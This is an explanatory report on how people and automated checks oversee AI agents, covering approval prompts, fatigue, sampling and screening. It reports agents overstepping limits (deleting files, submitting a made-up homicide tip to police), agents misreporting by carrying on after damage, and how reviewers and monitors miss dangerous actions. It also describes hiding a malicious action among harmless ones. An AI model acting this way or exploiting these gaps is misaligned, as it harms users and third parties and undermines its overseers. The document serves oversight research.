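This explanation fits the results, but the studies of agents did not test it directly. To do so, researchers would have to give everyone the same errors and vary only how much effort it takes to check them.

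For the bus memo, it suggests showing the unsourced electricity price beside the $1.76 million, with a link to the local utility's prices. Checking the price would then take minutes.

### Can an AI do the checking?

Because people miss so many errors, a company might ask another model to check the agents' work. A language model estimated that an independent AI judge could have reached the error in 70 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, and a human reviewer in 31. Nobody repeated the runs with either kind of reviewer to test these estimates.

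In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how such AI overseers respond to traces. They gave five models 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant. In one task, the user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The overseer saw the candidates, excerpts from customer reviews and the recommendation, which it had to accept or reject. Each wrong recommendation violated exactly one of the user's criteria, and one of the excerpts revealed the violation.

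The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews the same and varied the assistant's account of its work. The overseer saw one of four versions:

- no account;
- a summary in four steps;
- a detailed account that went through each criterion;
- a detailed account with an additional claim to have verified a particular criterion, which was false when the recommendation was wrong.

In half the cases, each review was labelled with the name of the restaurant it described. Three runs of every combination produced 4,551 usable judgments.

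A thorough-looking account didn't lead the overseers to accept more errors. They rejected 99.3% of the wrong recommendations when they had no account and 100% when they had the most elaborate one. In 98% of these rejections, they named the criterion that the restaurant actually violated.

The accounts made the models reject more correct recommendations. In the model most prone to these false alarms, the rate rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts became more detailed. Across all five models, each step up in detail raised the odds of a false alarm by about 44%, which would take a model from wrongly rejecting 50% of correct recommendations to rejecting 59%.

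Testing accuracy only on wrong answers would miss this, because an overseer that rejects everything catches every error. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish between how well an overseer tells good work from bad and how much doubt it needs before rejecting something. The accounts mainly affected this threshold. When the reviews had no labels, the overseer cited the difficulty of knowing which restaurant a review described in about 60% of false alarms. Adding labels removed that reason and prevented many, but not all, of the false alarms. The effect appeared mostly in three models with downloadable weights, while two versions of Claude Opus barely changed.

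We can't infer from these results how people would behave. The evidence against every wrong recommendation was in a short text that the model received in full, but people skip things, and participants in the web-agent studies sometimes left relevant screenshots unopened. The effect on people may even be the opposite, since the reasoning traces in Palod and colleagues' experiment made them more willing to accept right answers.

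An AI overseer that catches nearly all visible errors may still miss hidden ones. Without the local price of electricity or a way to look it up, it would have nothing to compare the $18,000 with.

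## Do people still review carefully when approvals become routine?

The people in those experiments knew their job was to judge the work, and most of them judged only a handful of answers. A coding agent may pause dozens or hundreds of times a day to ask a developer for permission to take a particular action. Nearly all of these actions are harmless, and the developer usually wants to get on with something else.

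### How often people refuse

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people were careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand deserved a refusal. The users' settings are better evidence that many no longer wanted to review commands. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned off approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that let an agent do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all requests turned off.

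Plans and commands differ in ways that affect how often people reject them, so people may not be reviewing plans 13 times as carefully as commands. A plan usually arrives once, before the work starts, in ordinary language. A user may reject it because they prefer another reasonable approach or have just remembered a requirement. A command is a technical step in work the user has already asked for, and refusing it delays that work. People who ask to see a plan have presumably also set aside time to read it. To compare the two fairly, researchers would need to hide the same danger in a plan and in a command.

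People who reject plans often may still reject the wrong ones. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, people who took part in planning were no better at knowing when to trust the outcome.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

To find out how often people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. An automated check, in which a model approves or blocks each action in place of a person, then judged the same commands.

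The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the automated check stopped 89%. Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed every command that the check let through, they would have stopped only six more, bringing the combined total to 943 commands, or 89.6%.

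Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. The automated check was equally effective throughout the session.

Planting only one command per person kept the testers from becoming suspicious, but it also meant each person gave only a single yes or no. The result could mean that everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven, or that one person in seven reads every request and the rest read none. The remedies differ, because in the second case a company could assign the careful readers to the riskiest work.

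The artificial workspace could have biased the result in either direction. Testers had no code of their own to lose, which gave them less reason to read closely. But they knew someone was assessing them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

The drop from 17% to 5% fits what psychologists know about automation bias and dull monitoring jobs. But unless the number of requests before the dangerous one was random, the testers who saw it late may have differed from the others. For example, in a session of fixed length, people who click through requests quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner.

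The comparison also lacks a false-alarm rate, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports one from a separate test, in which the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's own coding agents. At that rate, blocking everything doesn't explain a good score on dangerous commands.

Anthropic published the experiment to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. In a pilot described by Anthropic (2026), outside groups from Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit METR designed their own studies of the company's usage data, but none examined permission requests.

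These weaknesses probably couldn't reverse a gap as large as 75 percentage points, but 13.6% is still a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects.

Evidence from real work is consistent with this but weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users could choose between the two modes, so the groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, it doesn't show how common such harm is overall.

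### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions published in February, gives a more favourable picture of experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often. People with around 10 sessions stopped Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

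Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

Other explanations are less encouraging. Someone who has turned off permission requests can no longer refuse a command, so their main way to object is to interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more guidance. People who found Claude Code unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

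The reasons for interrupting are mixed too. A model sorted 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reasons were these:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

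At most about a third of interventions clearly involved correcting Claude, and some of those users were only adding information. The number of interventions is also a doubtful measure of supervision. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The data therefore show less supervision of individual actions. Supervision could still be better overall if people interrupt in time to prevent harm, but the study did not measure this. There is reason to doubt that they do, because the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said they rarely watched their agents at work.

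People also seemed to supervise less as the work got harder. When other companies' software used Claude, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. These are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, even though a complex task has more places where an error could go unnoticed.

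Anthropic concludes that lawmakers should not require people to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. The company would benefit from such a policy, but its experiment with the testers does support not requiring approval for every action. The standard of effective monitoring and intervention is harder to apply outside software, where Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

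### What a permission request leaves out

Even an attentive reader could not properly assess some approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports about coding agents misusing file access. In 158 of them, someone had suffered actual harm, such as a wiped drive. The others described attacks that researchers had demonstrated or weaknesses that could lead to harm.

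User review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without asking. In 31, the request did not reveal what the command would do. (Some cases involved both.)

A request to run "python3 setup.py" shows the program's name but not its contents, so a user who approves it also approves any malicious code hidden in the file. Short commands can also have unexpected effects. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's entire home directory, because that symbol normally stands for the directory. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have had to know this and notice that the agent had not marked the symbol as part of a file name.

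Long commands have the opposite problem. In one example, OpenAI's Codex displayed a dense one-line script for replacing a word in a file. The user could allow it and also choose never to be asked again about "sed -i", a command that rewrites files, but that choice covers far more than the edit on the screen.

Asking the agent what happened may not help either. In 68% of cases where a report described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

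People are more likely to report a wiped drive than a session where nothing went wrong, so we can't tell from these numbers how often agents damage files. Some cases also had more than one cause. Zhong and colleagues found that the model contributed to 168 cases and the software around it to 218, so better human review would have been only one of several ways to prevent the damage.

### When an interruption wastes attention

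Agents also correct some of their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents ReInBench, a collection of 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop programs. Two models marked possible errors, and three researchers checked every one. The agents corrected 725 of the 1,403 errors without help.

| | Computer tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,202 | 201 |
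| Corrected by the agent | 54.8% | 32.8% |
| Typical (median) number of steps to correct | 2 | 3 |
| Longest correction | 78 steps | 48 steps |

In one run, an agent searching for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognised the problem one step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that. A person who intervened immediately would have been attending to a problem the agent was about to solve.

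Waiting a few steps is therefore sensible if the agent can undo its mistake, but a bad idea if the next step sends an email or deletes the only copy of a file. Even when waiting is safe, it may not help, because agents left almost half of their errors uncorrected, including two-thirds of those on websites. They completed 60% of tasks when they corrected every error, but only 18% when they corrected some, about the same as when they corrected none.

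Duan and colleagues also trained a program to predict which errors an agent would not correct. It identified 59% to 75% of them, depending on the model that ran the agent. The researchers did not intervene, so they haven't shown that waiting leads to better results. Their data also come from older models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9% of its errors on the computer tasks, compared with 45.6% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer models may need less help with errors of this kind.

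An agent that types into the wrong field gets an obvious clue when the wrong page appears. The bus analyst gets none.

### A model of limited attention

If people pay less attention with every request, asking about more actions could let more danger through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this idea with a simulation. A program scores the risk of each action an agent proposes, allows those with low scores and sends the rest to a simulated reviewer. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on the number of earlier reviews, $\ell$:

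$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

Here $C$ is the number of reviews the person can do before getting tired. If $C$ is 25, they catch all dangerous actions at first, 60% after 45 reviews, and 20% after 65 or more.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and looked for the share of actions to send to the reviewer that would let the least danger through:

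| Reviews before fatigue ($C$) | Best share to send | Danger that gets through at this share | Danger that gets through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same fatigue by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. When the program sent 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack kept failing until there were about 100 harmless actions.

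The simulation involved no people, and Turan makes clear that its result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Even when exhausted, the simulated reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17% at their best. If real reviewers missed most dangerous actions from the start and got no worse, then in this model, showing them more actions would not let more dangerous ones through. The simulation shows how too many requests could lead reviewers to miss more dangerous actions, but it doesn't measure how many requests a real person can handle.

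It also assumes there is a correct answer about which actions are dangerous. When Turan had a language model play three types of reviewer, the "cautious" one rated 45 of the 125 actions safe and the "pragmatic" one rated 87 safe. A company has to decide how much risk it accepts before it can work out how many requests are too many.

### A log that nobody read in time

A company can let agents work without asking for approval and keep a log of their actions. This avoids interrupting people, but the log offers no protection until a person or a program examines it and acts on it.

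Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an automated test at Anthropic on 18 July 2026, in which the model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up and carried out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, on a Philadelphia police site, had a form for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled it in and claimed to have seen someone matching the description, although the site contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

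Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip, but then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

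The tip had been in those records since July. Anthropic later quoted the model's words, so it evidently had a record of the run as well. Neither record led to a warning before October, and the spam label kept the tip from reaching detectives.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having had "minimal real-world impact". The company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

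With an automatic alert for every form submitted to an outside website, someone might have noticed the tip within days. But a test that visits random pages could trigger so many alerts that people would stop reading those too. A log is useful only if someone has time to investigate it, a deadline for doing so, and a way to pick out the few entries that matter.

### Alternatives to approving every step

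A person who reviews only the plan makes one decision per task instead of hundreds, but gives up control over what happens afterwards, when an agent may depart from the plan or follow it using bad data.

**Reviewing changes before they take effect** lets users see what a command did instead of guessing what it will do. Zhong and colleagues built a system that holds an agent's changes to files until the user accepts or discards them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual with fewer interruptions. But holding back file changes doesn't stop an agent from reading a password and sending it to an attacker, so the system still has to ask before it allows access to sensitive files. Users can also end up approving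 a long list of changes without reading it.

**Sampling** means examining a few runs thoroughly and leaving the rest. Suppose a flaw appears in a share $p$ of all runs, and a reviewer who looks at an affected run recognises the flaw with probability $d$. The chance of discovering it in $n$ randomly chosen runs is

$$1 - (1 - pd)^n$$

For 20 runs, this gives:

| How common the flaw is | Reviewer always recognises it | Reviewer recognises it 40% of the time |
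|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 10 | 88% | 56% |
| 1 run in 100 | 18% | 8% |

The 40% is close to the share of silent defects that participants fixed in the coding experiment. Sampling works best for recurring faults, such as a wrong price in a standing prompt, though a reviewer who overlooks the price in one memo may well overlook it in the next 19. Sampling won't prevent most one-off errors, and a small sample would probably have missed the Philadelphia tip.

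**Automated screening** lets a model judge each action and involves a person only when necessary. In Claude Code, edits within the user's project and actions that only read files skip screening. For the rest, the model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't mislead it. A fast filter blocks anything suspicious, and a slower review then clears most false alarms. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops and asks the user.

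Any task an orchestrator gives a subagent can look like the user's own request. Anthropic therefore screens the task when the orchestrator delegates it, then screens the subagent's actions before the results go back.

With screening, no person reviews the dangerous actions that the check wrongly passes as safe. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, the check missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not given it permission to overwrite the project's history.

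Anthropic says the check is an improvement for people who would otherwise skip the requests, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.
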